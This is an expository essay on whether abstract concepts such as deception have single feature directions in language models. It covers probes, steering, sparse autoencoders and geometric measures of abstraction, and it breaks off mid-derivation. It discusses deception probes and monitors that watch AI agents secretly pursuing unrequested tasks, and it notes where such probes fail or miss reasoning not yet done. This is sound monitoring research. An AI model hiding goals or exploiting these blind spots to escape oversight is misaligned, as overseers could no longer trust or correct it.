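# Is There a Ceiling on How Abstract a Single Learned Feature Direction Can Be?

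## Feature directions and the question of a ceiling

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by running lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list at a given layer for a given input is called an activation. An activation of three thousand numbers is also a point in a space of three thousand dimensions, and much of the research into how networks work internally studies how positions in that space relate to the input's meaning.

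One pattern turns up again and again. As some property of the input becomes more present, the activation moves along a fixed line, and roughly the same line whatever else the input contains. That line, taken with its orientation, is a feature direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list published directions for the gender of a noun, the sentiment of a film review and the latitude of a place. Their list also has truthfulness, sycophancy and deception, which are a good deal further from anything visible on the page. It is an open question how far this can go. At some point concepts may become too abstract for one direction to carry, so that the network has to spread them over several. ("Abstract" can itself mean several things, among them indifference to wording and a high place in a hierarchy of categories.)

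### Activations, the residual stream and directions

Current language models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one activation for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the layers share this activation. Each layer reads from it by taking weighted sums of its numbers, computes something, and adds the result back in. The activation is therefore a running total, called the residual stream, of the token's starting values and everything the layers have added so far. Whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

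In a system like this, any later layer can easily use a property that lies along one direction, because it can recover the property's strength with a single weighted sum. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave this as one reason to expect directions. The paper's claim that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space is now known as the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version holds that all the features a network uses are directions, and the weak version holds that some are.

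A three-dimensional example shows how a direction is read. Suppose the direction for "this text is about the sea" is d = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), a vector of length 1, and a text produces the activation (3, 0, 3). Projecting the activation onto d means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results: 3 × 2/3 + 0 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 = 4. A second text, with activation (1, 4, 0), gives 2/3 + 4/3 + 0 = 2, so it is half as much about the sea. The projection reduces each input to one number and discards everything else, so the activations (0, 0, 6) and (0, 12, 0) also score 4, although they have little in common with (3, 0, 3).

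A neuron is a single entry in the list, so its direction points along one axis, as (0, 1, 0) does, while a general direction can put weight on every axis. Single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the residual stream, the individual axes have no special role, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Elsewhere in a network, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons, and some do. Even so, failing to find a "deception neuron" would be very weak evidence that no deception direction exists.

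The main explanation for such mixed neurons is superposition, the storage of more features than the layer has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number grows exponentially with *n* if the directions need only be nearly at right angles. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were common in the data, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so the features interfere, and one feature at full strength adds about 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour. The network can tolerate this as long as few features are active together, because little interference adds up and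 later nonlinear steps can filter out small amounts.

Interference also means that the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction along which the network writes it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy". For example, suppose the network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). A text with cat at 2 and happy at 3 has the activation 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1) = (5, 3). Projecting this onto the cat direction gives 5 instead of 2, because the happy direction overlaps with it. Taking the dot product with (1, −1), which is at right angles to the happy direction, gives the correct value, 5 − 3 = 2. So a "direction for deception" could mean the vector the network writes along or the vector that best reads the feature, and a study that finds one has not necessarily found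 the other.

The same paper bounds the number of neurons a layer needs to represent its features. If at most *k* of *m* features are active at once, on the order of *k*² log *m* neurons are enough for weighted sums to recover every feature to a given accuracy, and the authors prove that a layer cannot use far fewer. The required number of neurons grows quickly with the number of features active at once, but only logarithmically with the total number of features. A shortage of neurons is therefore a poor reason to expect abstract concepts to lack directions of their own.

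### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

Researchers most commonly find a direction by training a linear probe. They collect labeled inputs, such as true and false statements, record the model's activations at some layer, and fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from the activations. The classifier's weights are the direction. If the probe also works on inputs unlike those it was trained on, the property can be read along that direction for those inputs too.

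The standard measure of success is AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen input that has the property than to a randomly chosen input that lacks it, with ties counting half. Suppose a detector scores two lies 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest statements 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest statement, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and one well below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank inputs in the wrong order.

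A high AUROC can still hide large differences in practice, since a working alarm needs a threshold and can afford few false positives. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compared probes with monitors that read only the visible actions of AI agents, some of which were secretly pursuing a task that the user had not asked for. In one set of test environments the best probe and the best text monitor were nearly level, at 0.987 and 0.977. Yet when the researchers allowed false alarms on 1% of innocent steps, their best probe on one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a leading text monitor did. (That probe combined many layers and tokens, so it was a more elaborate instrument than a single direction.)

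A probe cannot establish that the network uses the direction. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and recommend using them only to generate hypotheses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that many probes can reach the same accuracy while picking out different directions.

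A probe's failure is also ambiguous. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black stone" against "white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, which suggested that the network did not store the board along directions. But probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%, so the network did have directions for the board, and the researchers had first probed for the wrong concept. Any claim that an abstract concept has no direction is open to the same objection.

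Steering tests whether a direction has a causal influence on the model's behaviour. Researchers take a direction, often the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, and add a multiple of it while the model is running. In the toy case above, adding 3d = (2, 1, 2) to the second text's activation raises its sea score from 2 to 5. If the model then starts to write about the sea, the direction can cause that behaviour. However, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction recovered from a limited set of contrasting prompts can also pick up factors that occur alongside the intended one. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the direction is also not unique, because adding any component that does not affect the output leaves the behaviour the same.

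More troublingly, a direction can drive a behaviour without being the means by which the model normally produces it. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered one model to put verbs into the past tense and another to translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the natural change in the activation when the model does the task. At natural size, they had almost no effect. Copying in the model's own natural activation at the steered layer alone had less than 2% of the effect of copying it in at that layer and all later ones.

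The same authors also found a case where the stronger claim holds. They trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then altered the activation at a written state, without changing the visible text, and checked how the model handled the next move. In two versions of the task, it applied the move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. Editing a single direction, out of 3,584 dimensions, was enough for the full effect in one version, and the other took two. This is about as strong as evidence of use gets, but it comes from an artificial task with known rules. Nobody can write down the rule by which a model should continue from an altered "intention", so the test is hard to apply to the concepts that matter most here.

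Probes and steering both start from a concept that a person has chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations alone. It is a small second network that rewrites each activation *x* as a fixed offset *b* plus a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each entry *i* in the dictionary is a latent, with a direction $d_i$ and an activity $f_i(x)$ that is zero or positive. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises total activity, so only a few latents are active on any one input. Researchers then name a latent by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion recorded activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

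An SAE can find directions that nobody was looking for. The name a researcher gives such a direction is a guess until further tests support it. A concept's absence from the SAE's dictionary is also weak evidence that the model has no direction for it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features, and three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of those features.

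### Three possible ceilings

Because each tool tests something different, the question of a ceiling is three questions. There could be a limit on how abstract the features are that a network represents along one direction, that it uses in that form, or that current tools can find.

Lee and colleagues give definitions that fit the first two. They fix a model, a location inside it, a feature with its labels, and a range of inputs. The feature is linearly represented there if some set of weighted sums predicts the labels with an error below a chosen tolerance. For a single direction, one weighted sum must meet that tolerance. The model uses the representation if intervening on it changes the output as a change in the feature should. A ceiling on representation would mean that, past some level of abstraction, no single weighted sum meets the tolerance at any layer. A ceiling on use could exist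 even when probes predict the labels very well, because a concept can be readable along one direction while the model's computation relies on something else.

The known exceptions to the strong hypothesis do not suggest a ceiling on abstractness. Language models place the days of the week on a circle and the numbers in two-digit sums on a spiral, and some older recurrent networks store a token's position in nested shells. These are simple concepts, while more abstract ones such as truthfulness and political leaning have been found as single directions. The evidence is weak because it covers only the concepts researchers chose to look for, but so far a concept's shape seems to matter more than its abstractness in determining whether one direction is enough. The days of the week need two dimensions because they form a cycle, with Sunday next to Monday. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally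 Linear* (2024) revises the superposition hypothesis to allow features with several dimensions.

A feature that needs several dimensions can still be linear. Chris Olah argues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the important properties of linearity are that features add together and grow by scaling, which a feature of several dimensions can also do. Even on a circle, one fixed property such as "it is Tuesday" still corresponds to a direction. Whether a single direction can represent a concept therefore depends largely on whether the concept is one point on a larger structure or the whole structure.

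Current tools may impose the lowest ceiling. Olah notes that an SAE with 13 million features had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while the model it was trained on, a version of Claude, also contained information about small coffee shops and street intersections. He infers that the model has at least a hundred times more features than the SAE found, most of them too rare for it to pick up. The interpretability company Goodfire found in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* that SAEs also break curved structures into pieces. One latent covers the cold end of a temperature scale and another covers the hot end, but no single latent covers the whole scale. Someone examining the latents one at a time could conclude that the network has no general concept of temperature.

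Which ceiling matters depends on the application. An auditor looking for concepts nobody has thought of is limited by the tools for finding them. A developer who wants to remove a trait by subtracting a direction needs the model to use that direction. A monitor that watches a running AI system for deceptive intent needs less, because it only has to read the model's activations. But if it relies on one direction, that direction must exist and keep the same meaning in situations the monitor's builders never sampled. Results so far are mixed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for deception probes in one setting and about 0.37 in others, where the probes scored honest cases above deceptive ones more often than not. Hollinsworth and colleagues, whose probes are among the strongest so far, trained them to detect statements a model believes to be false and deliberately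 left out intent.

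## Four meanings of "abstract" and how each is measured

Whether deceptiveness is too abstract for one direction to represent depends on what "abstract" means. Researchers use the word for at least four properties, and a concept can have a lot of one and very little of another.

A direction for "dog" is abstract in the sense of invariance if its reading stays the same when the surface form changes, for example from the English word to the Chinese word or a photograph. "Animal" is more abstract than "dog" in the sense of category level because it covers more kinds of thing. Alignment across contexts means that a concept has the same direction in every context. "Dog" would lack this if the step from "no dog" to "dog" pointed one way in news reports and another way in children's stories, as it might. "The dog is chasing the cat" has relational content because it depends on how the two animals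 are related, and a text can mention both without saying that the dog is chasing the cat.

### Invariance and category level

Researchers measure invariance by changing an input's form while keeping its subject the same, then comparing the readings. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this for a latent in an SAE they trained on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The latent is most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. They gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after deleting any English in brackets. In every language, this latent had the highest average activity of the SAE's 34 million latents. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, even though the SAE was trained only on text.

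So the latent is highly invariant, but it represents one particular object, which is at or near the bottom of a hierarchy of categories. A smaller SAE on the same model had latents for broader categories. One covered popular tourist attractions, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel, and another covered transit infrastructure, including trains, ferries and wormholes.

Invariance and category level are easy to confuse because both involve ignoring differences. An invariant feature responds to different forms of the same thing, such as "poodle" and its French name "caniche", while a feature for a higher category responds to different things, such as a poodle and a terrier. A feature can be high in category level without being invariant. For example, a detector for the letters a-n-i-m-a-l tracks a very general concept but misses every photograph of an animal.

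The bridge latent's strongest activity is almost all on the bridge, but its weaker activity extends to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that when the latent is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge, so the name fits only its strongest activity. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they found it harder to measure how reliably a latent responds to all the text that fits its description, which a full test of invariance would require.

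Invariance also depends on which changes one tests. Another Sonnet latent responds to errors in code. It is active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence about turning right. It is invariant to a change of programming language but not to a change from code to prose, and no single number would capture both facts.

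Category level has a ready-made measure, at least for words. WordNet, a database of English vocabulary, arranges nouns in a hierarchy under the single root "entity". *Dynamic semantic networks for exploration of creative thinking* (2025) scores a word *w* as

$$\text{Abstraction}(w) = 1 - \frac{T(w) - 1}{T_{\max} - 1}$$

where *T*(*w*) is the number of steps in the shortest chain from the root to the word, counting both ends, and the deepest chain has 19. "Entity" scores 1, a word at depth 10 scores 1 − 9/18 = 0.5, and a word at the very bottom scores 0. (*SemEval-2021 Task 4* (2021) uses the longest chain instead, which can give a different ranking.) The weakness of any such score is that depth partly reflects how finely lexicographers have divided a subject. *Word Ladders* (2024) gives the example of insects, where WordNet descends from beetle through lamellicorn beetle and scarabaeid to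 dung beetle and finally *Scarabaeus sacer*. Few English speakers know that many kinds of beetle.

A feature direction has no entry in WordNet, so one has to find the narrowest category that covers the inputs with high readings, then check members of that category that were not used to find the direction. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) ran this kind of check on brain recordings in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, training classifiers on half the pictures in each category and testing them on the other half.

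### Alignment across contexts

Alignment has the most exact definition of the four. Suppose a network with only two numbers in its activations processes pictures of red and blue circles and squares. The average activations are as follows.

| | Circles | Squares | Shape direction (squares − circles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Blue | (0, 4) | (3, 3) | (3, −1) |

The cosine similarity of the two shape directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

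$$\frac{3 \times 3 + 1 \times (-1)}{\sqrt{10} \times \sqrt{10}} = \frac{8}{10} = 0.8$$

A cosine of 1 would mean that shape has the same direction in both colours, and 0 would mean that the two directions are at right angles. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, define abstraction as this cosine. Each shape direction here is the sum of a constant part, (3, 0), and a part that flips sign with colour, (0, 1). When the two parts are at right angles, the paper gives the cosine as (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), which falls as ν grows, where ν is the squared length of the flipping part divided by that of the constant part. Here ν is 1/9, which again gives 0.8.

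Now suppose we train a probe on the red objects alone. It scores an activation (*x*, *y*) as 3*x* + *y*, so the average red circle gets 0, the average red square gets 10, and the natural threshold is 5. On blue objects, the same probe gives an average of 4 for circles and 12 for squares. It still classifies both correctly, but the gap has shrunk from 10 to 8, and the average blue circle is only 1 below the threshold.

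If both blue averages move up by 2, to (0, 6) and (3, 5), the shape directions and their cosine stay the same. But the scores become 6 for the average blue circle and 14 for the average blue square, and the probe now classifies that circle as a square. Its AUROC on blue objects would not change, because squares still outrank circles by the same margin. A probe can therefore still rank objects correctly in a new context when its old threshold no longer classifies them correctly.

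Resetting the threshold for blue objects solves that problem, but imperfect alignment still costs accuracy when individual activations vary around the averages. Yang and colleagues derive an approximate error rate for this case:

$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{\|u_{\text{blue}}\|}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

Here α is the cosine, ‖*u*<sub>blue</sub>‖ is the length of the blue shape direction (√10, or about 3.16), σ is the spread of the blue scores along the probe's unit-length direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, the red probe misclassifies about 10.3% of blue objects, compared with 5.7% for a probe along the blue direction itself. With σ = 0.5, the red probe's error is only 0.6%, so the effect of a 0.8 cosine depends on the noise. At a cosine of 0 the probe performs at chance, and at a negative cosine it does worse, which is one possible reason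 why some deception probes fall below chance in some settings.

This way of measuring abstraction comes from neuroscience. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Every 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses to all four images switched without warning. After seeing one or more images under the new rules, the monkeys did better than chance on images they had not yet seen since the switch, so they had apparently inferred that all the rules had changed. The researchers call the set of rules in force the context. Nothing on the screen revealed it in the trials they analysed.

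They used two measures. One is the parallelism score, the average cosine between a variable's directions in different conditions. The experiment had eight conditions, and a variable such as context splits them into two groups of four. Pairing each condition in one group with a condition in the other gives four directions, and the cosines between them are averaged over all six pairs of directions. The researchers tried all 24 possible pairings of conditions and kept the highest average, so they did not have to assume which conditions belong together. The toy example has only two possible pairings. The one not used above pairs red squares with blue circles and blue squares with red circles, which gives the directions (3, −3) and (3, 3) and a cosine of 0. The parallelism score for shape is therefore the higher value, 0.8.

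The other measure, cross-condition generalisation, is how well a linear classifier trained on some of the conditions performs on the rest. This is stricter than an ordinary test on held-out data, where the new examples come from the same conditions as the training examples. If the conditions were placed at random in a high-dimensional space, a linear classifier could separate almost any grouping of them and pass the ordinary test, but it would perform at chance on conditions not used in training. Bernardi and colleagues count a variable as abstract only if its cross-condition score is clearly better than random placement would give.

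The two tests gave different results in the monkeys' brains. Just before an image appeared, context was abstract by the cross-condition test in all three areas. After it appeared, an ordinary classifier could still read context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition performance there was at chance. The difference seems to matter for behaviour. When the monkeys made mistakes, the cross-condition score for context before the image was 7 to 11 percentage points lower, while ordinary decoding did not change significantly. This is only a correlation, though, and the paper notes that an animal could in principle solve the task with a large look-up table, without representing context abstractly.

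They found the same gap in a small artificial network trained to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even, and as larger than 4 or not. Eight digits can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. An ordinary classifier could read nearly all of these splits almost perfectly from the network's last hidden layer, but only the two that the network had learned to output passed the cross-condition test. Checking a probe for an abstract concept on more data of the kind it was trained on is the weaker test, and a high score on it is poor evidence of a common direction.

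A high parallelism score does not guarantee generalisation either. The score does not account for noise or for how far apart the groups are. It also does not detect when a change of context moves the activations along the probe's own direction, as happened when the blue objects moved up by 2.

Superficial properties can also have high alignment. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, turned the monkey task into text, with nonsense words such as "baf" and "teq" in place of images, and gave it to open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. Which nonsense word the model has just read is about as superficial a property as text can have, yet its parallelism score across the two contexts was above 0.95. The hidden context scored only about 0.41 across words in sessions where the model failed to infer the switch, and 0.50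 in sessions where it succeeded. When Zeng and Wang trained models to make the task variables' directions more parallel, the share of sessions with successful inference rose from 16% to 43%. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation would be that alignment helps a model use what it represents.

### Relational content

A property is relational if no single part of the input determines it. To test whether a direction tracks such a property, one can keep the parts and change their relation, for example by turning "the dog is chasing the cat" into "the cat is chasing the dog". The direction's reading should change. It should stay the same when one replaces the parts but keeps the relation.

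Templeton and colleagues describe a latent that passes a fair version of this test. It is active on the name of a function in computer code if that function adds numbers. The latent was active on the name "bar" when the code defined "bar" as adding its two inputs, but not when the code defined it as multiplying them. Because the name was the same in both cases, the latent's activity has to depend on the link between the name and a definition elsewhere in the text. The latent was also active on "bar" when "bar" called another function that did the adding. When the researchers set the latent to five times its maximum activity on code that multiplied 1 by 2, the model's output described the function as returning a sum and gave the answer 3.

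A concept can have relational content without being high in category level. Addition, for example, is an elementary operation and a narrower category than arithmetic. Relations can also be separated from the things that stand in them. *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex* describes a brain-imaging experiment that placed different objects on two graphs. It reports that activity in that region reflected the distance between an object's position on one graph and the previous object's position on the other, whatever the objects were. A lie is also relational, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. It is a harder case than the addition function, whose definition appears in the text.

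### Human ratings of concreteness

In everyday speech, "abstract" usually describes something that cannot be seen or touched. Psychologists measure this by asking people to rate words. In *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*, Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman (2014) had more than 4,000 people rate words from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that people can experience the thing directly through the senses or by doing it, and a 1 meant that they need other words to explain it.

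These ratings and category level measure different things, though people often treat them as one scale. *Distributional Measures of Semantic Abstraction* distinguishes them, and quotes ratings of 5.0 for "banana" and 1.45 for "glory". In *concreteness ratings*, a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, "vertebrate" is rated 4.38, even though the category includes every fish, bird and mammal, while "untruthfulness" is rated 1.73.

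The difference in ratings between "untruthfulness" and "banana" doesn't show that untruthfulness is much harder for a network to represent. "Noisy" is rated 1.69, yet a few lines of code can measure how loud a recording is by averaging the squares of its samples. Brysbaert and colleagues told their raters to consider all the senses, but the raters apparently thought mostly of sight and touch, since the ratings went down slightly as the role of hearing in a word's meaning went up. "Banana", at the very top of the scale, is hard to recognise from raw pixels, which change with the light, the angle and the fruit's ripeness.

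Concreteness ratings describe how people learn what a word means. They don't measure how hard a property is for a network to compute, which depends on how the property relates to the network's input. A language model trained only on text gets no sensory input from bananas, so the concept of a banana is not obviously easier for it to compute than the concept of glory.

The averages are also least reliable in the middle of the scale. If half the raters give a word 1 and the other half give it 5, its average is 3, the same as if everyone had chosen 3. *Beyond concreteness* gives "game" and "side" as examples of words that people interpret as either concrete or abstract. A study comparing directions for concrete and abstract words would do better to use words from the two ends of the scale.

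### Where a ceiling is plausible

If "abstract" means invariant to surface form, there is little reason to expect a ceiling. A network that has computed what an input is about can represent that along one direction and the surface form along others, and the bridge latent suggests that Claude 3 Sonnet does roughly this. There may be practical limits, since the code-error latent doesn't activate on errors in prose, but they look like limits on what the network has learned to group together.

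A high category level alone is not much of an obstacle either. One direction can be enough to detect "animal" if the activations for all animals share some component, however much they differ otherwise. A ceiling could appear for categories whose members have almost nothing in common. "Entity", at the top of WordNet, applies to everything, so a probe has no counterexamples to separate from the examples.

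Alignment is better thought of as the way to detect a ceiling. If concepts above some level of abstraction had no single direction, the cosines between their directions in different contexts would fall toward 0. Zeng and Wang's hidden context had a parallelism score of about 0.5, but this rose to about 0.87 in the higher layers when they applied their geometric training there, so the lower score was not a fixed limit.

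A ceiling is most plausible for relational content. A probe adds up a separate contribution from each number in its input, but a relation such as "the statement contradicts the belief" depends on a comparison between those numbers. If earlier layers have already computed the comparison and stored the result, one direction is enough to read it, as with the addition latent. If they have not, the probe may be unable to detect whether the statement and the belief match, even when its input encodes both.

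## What one direction can and cannot express

The suspicion that relations are hard for a single direction rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Reading a property along one direction means taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation.
2. Some properties are not weighted sums of the properties they depend on.
3. Only a limited amount of computation takes place before any given layer.
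4. Training builds a direction for a property only if that lowers the loss, the error score that training reduces.

If all four are true, some properties will have no direction of their own at a given layer, because the earlier layers either could not compute them or were never trained to. Whether a property has its own direction does not depend on how abstract it is.

The premise about weighted sums is true of a linear probe by definition, but a network can take several steps to retrieve a property. Garg and colleagues found that weighted sums need a number of neurons that grows roughly as *k*², where *k* is the number of features active at once, while a nonlinear method needs a number that grows only in proportion to *k*. Adding a threshold and a nonlinear function after the weighted sum does not help much. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*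 (2026) shows that growth in proportion to *k* is also enough for weighted sums if they only have to work with high probability for a fixed set of active features. So a layer may hold features that no single weighted sum recovers reliably. Because every neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum, the network needs extra steps to use such a feature.

### A lie as a comparison

Lying illustrates the second premise. Let *b* be +1 if the speaker believes a statement and −1 if they believe it is false. Let *a* be +1 if they assert it and −1 if they deny it. On this simplified definition, which ignores intent to mislead, the speaker is lying when *a* and *b* differ.

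| Belief *b* | Assertion *a* | Lie? | max(0, *a* − *b*) | max(0, *b* − *a*) | Half the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No weighted sum of *a* and *b* can separate the lies from the honest cases. Suppose that, for some weights *u* and *v* and threshold *t*, *ua* + *vb* were above *t* for both lies and at or below *t* for both honest cases. The two lies give −*u* + *v* > *t* and *u* − *v* > *t*. Adding these gives 0 > 2*t*, so *t* is negative. The two honest cases give *u* + *v* ≤ *t* and −*u* − *v* ≤ *t*. Adding these gives 0 ≤ 2*t*, so *t* is not negative, which is a contradiction. The same steps rule out a sum that is lower for lies. On a graph, the four cases are the corners of a square with the lies at opposite corners, and no straight line can separate one pair of opposite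 corners from the other.

Logicians call this function exclusive or (XOR), and it is true when exactly one of the two properties holds. Most combinations of two yes-or-no properties are easier to express. For example, "believes it and asserts it" is true when *a* + *b* > 1.

The last three columns of the table show how a network can get around this limit. A rectified unit is a neuron that takes a weighted sum and replaces any negative result with zero. The outputs of two such units, one computing *a* − *b* and the other *b* − *a*, add up to |*a* − *b*|, and half of that is 1 for a lie and 0 otherwise. Every transformer layer contains a block of many such neurons (or smoother versions of them) and adds their outputs to the residual stream. If belief is on the first axis and assertion on the second, the block can write its result on a third. The activations for the two lies are then (1, −1,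 1) and (−1, 1, 1), those for the honest cases are (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0), and a probe that reads only the third number gets every case right.

The nonlinear step is essential because, as *Some additional SAE thoughts* points out, a purely linear layer can't make anything newly readable. If a probe worked after such a layer, multiplying the probe's weights by the layer's weights would give a probe that worked before the layer.

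So the lie has no direction before this block and a good one after it. The concept is equally abstract in both places, so the limit depends on how much computation has come before.

Whether a weighted sum can read a property also depends on which properties the network computed first. If *l* is +1 for a lie and −1 for an honest statement, then *l* = −*ab*, where *a* represents whether the speaker asserts the claim and *b* whether the speaker believes it. But it is also true that *a* = −*lb*, so in a network that had directions for belief and lying but none for assertion, no weighted sum could read whether the speaker asserts the claim. Something similar happened with the Othello network. A stone is "mine" if its colour matches the player whose turn it is, which is a comparison of the same form as a lie. The network had directions for the result of that comparison, and linear probes read the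 stone's plain colour badly.

### How much computation comes first

Comparing belief with assertion takes little computation. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures computation by its depth, the longest chain of elementary steps (such as adding or multiplying two numbers) that must happen one after another. By this measure, the two-unit lie detector has a depth of five: multiply, add, rectify, multiply, add. For Google's Gemma 3 models at the maximum text length, the paper gives upper bounds on the depth of producing one token, from 4,490 in the smallest model to 11,662 in the largest. Some shallower circuit might do the same job, and the bounds cover the whole network, so an early layer has far fewer steps behind it. Even so, a depth of five is a small part of the depth available.

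Getting the inputs is likely to take much more computation than comparing them. Before a network can compare what a speaker believes with what the speaker says, it has to infer the belief, perhaps from hints scattered over several pages.

Deceptive intent could be harder still, if it means acting in service of a long plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with problem size cannot solve some problems that a step-by-step computer solves efficiently. One of these is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing a sequence of actions when their results are uncertain. A network might therefore be unable to tell in a single pass whether a step belongs to such a plan, in which case no layer would have a direction for it. This limit applies to general solutions as problems grow, so it doesn't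 rule out shortcuts that work for plans of ordinary length.

Theorists have similar results for transformers in general. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers that answer without written reasoning inside TC⁰. This is the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size whose gates compare weighted sums with thresholds. XOR is well inside this class, even for many inputs, so these results don't rule out a transformer computing whether a statement is a lie.

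The limit loosens when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers (chain of thought), because each new token requires another pass through all the layers, and that pass can use everything the model has already written. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), information can move through at most *L* steps within one pass of an *L*-layer network, however long the input is, while writing *T* tokens sends it through *T* passes in sequence. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) states that *T* tokens of reasoning are enough for a fixed-depth transformer to simulate any circuit with *T* logic gates. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of steps strictly increases what a transformer can compute.

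A 2021 experiment cited in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) shows the effect in practice. A model with 6 billion parameters fell from 20.6% to 5.2% accuracy on school-level mathematics problems when researchers fine-tuned it to answer without intermediate steps. In the 2026 paper's own tests, written reasoning helped only on inherently sequential problems.

*Ceiling of a Task* shows that once the reasoning is finished, a model can get the answer from it in a single pass. A property can therefore lack a direction at the first token of a model's reasoning and have one at the last. An auditor who probes only the user's question might conclude that a model has no direction for "this plan requires misleading the user", when the model hasn't made the plan yet. The paper also notes that all of this holds even if the written steps are not an honest account of the reasoning,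 or are unintelligible to people.

Other proposed designs would loosen the limit by feeding the model's final activation back in as the next input, instead of having the model choose a word. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that hidden sequential computation rises drastically if people cannot interpret those activations.

### Why a probe can find almost anything

Even if the earlier layers could have computed a property, we still need to check whether they did. The obvious way is to train a probe, but in a space of thousands of dimensions, a probe can separate almost any two sufficiently small groups of examples.

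Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how many. Take *N* points in *d* dimensions, arranged without special coincidences (in three dimensions, for example, no three of the points may share a plane with the origin), and give each one of two labels. There are 2<sup>*N*</sup> ways to do this. The number of them that a weighted sum can separate, with its threshold fixed at zero, is

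$$C(N, d) = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{N-1}{k}$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. If a boundary that separates the existing points according to a given labelling can also pass exactly through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, so the old labelling gives two new ones. Otherwise it gives only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so *C*(*N*, *d* − 1) of the old labellings give two. Hence *C*(*N* + 1, *d*) = *C*(*N*, *d*) + *C*(*N*, *d* − 1), and repeating this step gives the sum.

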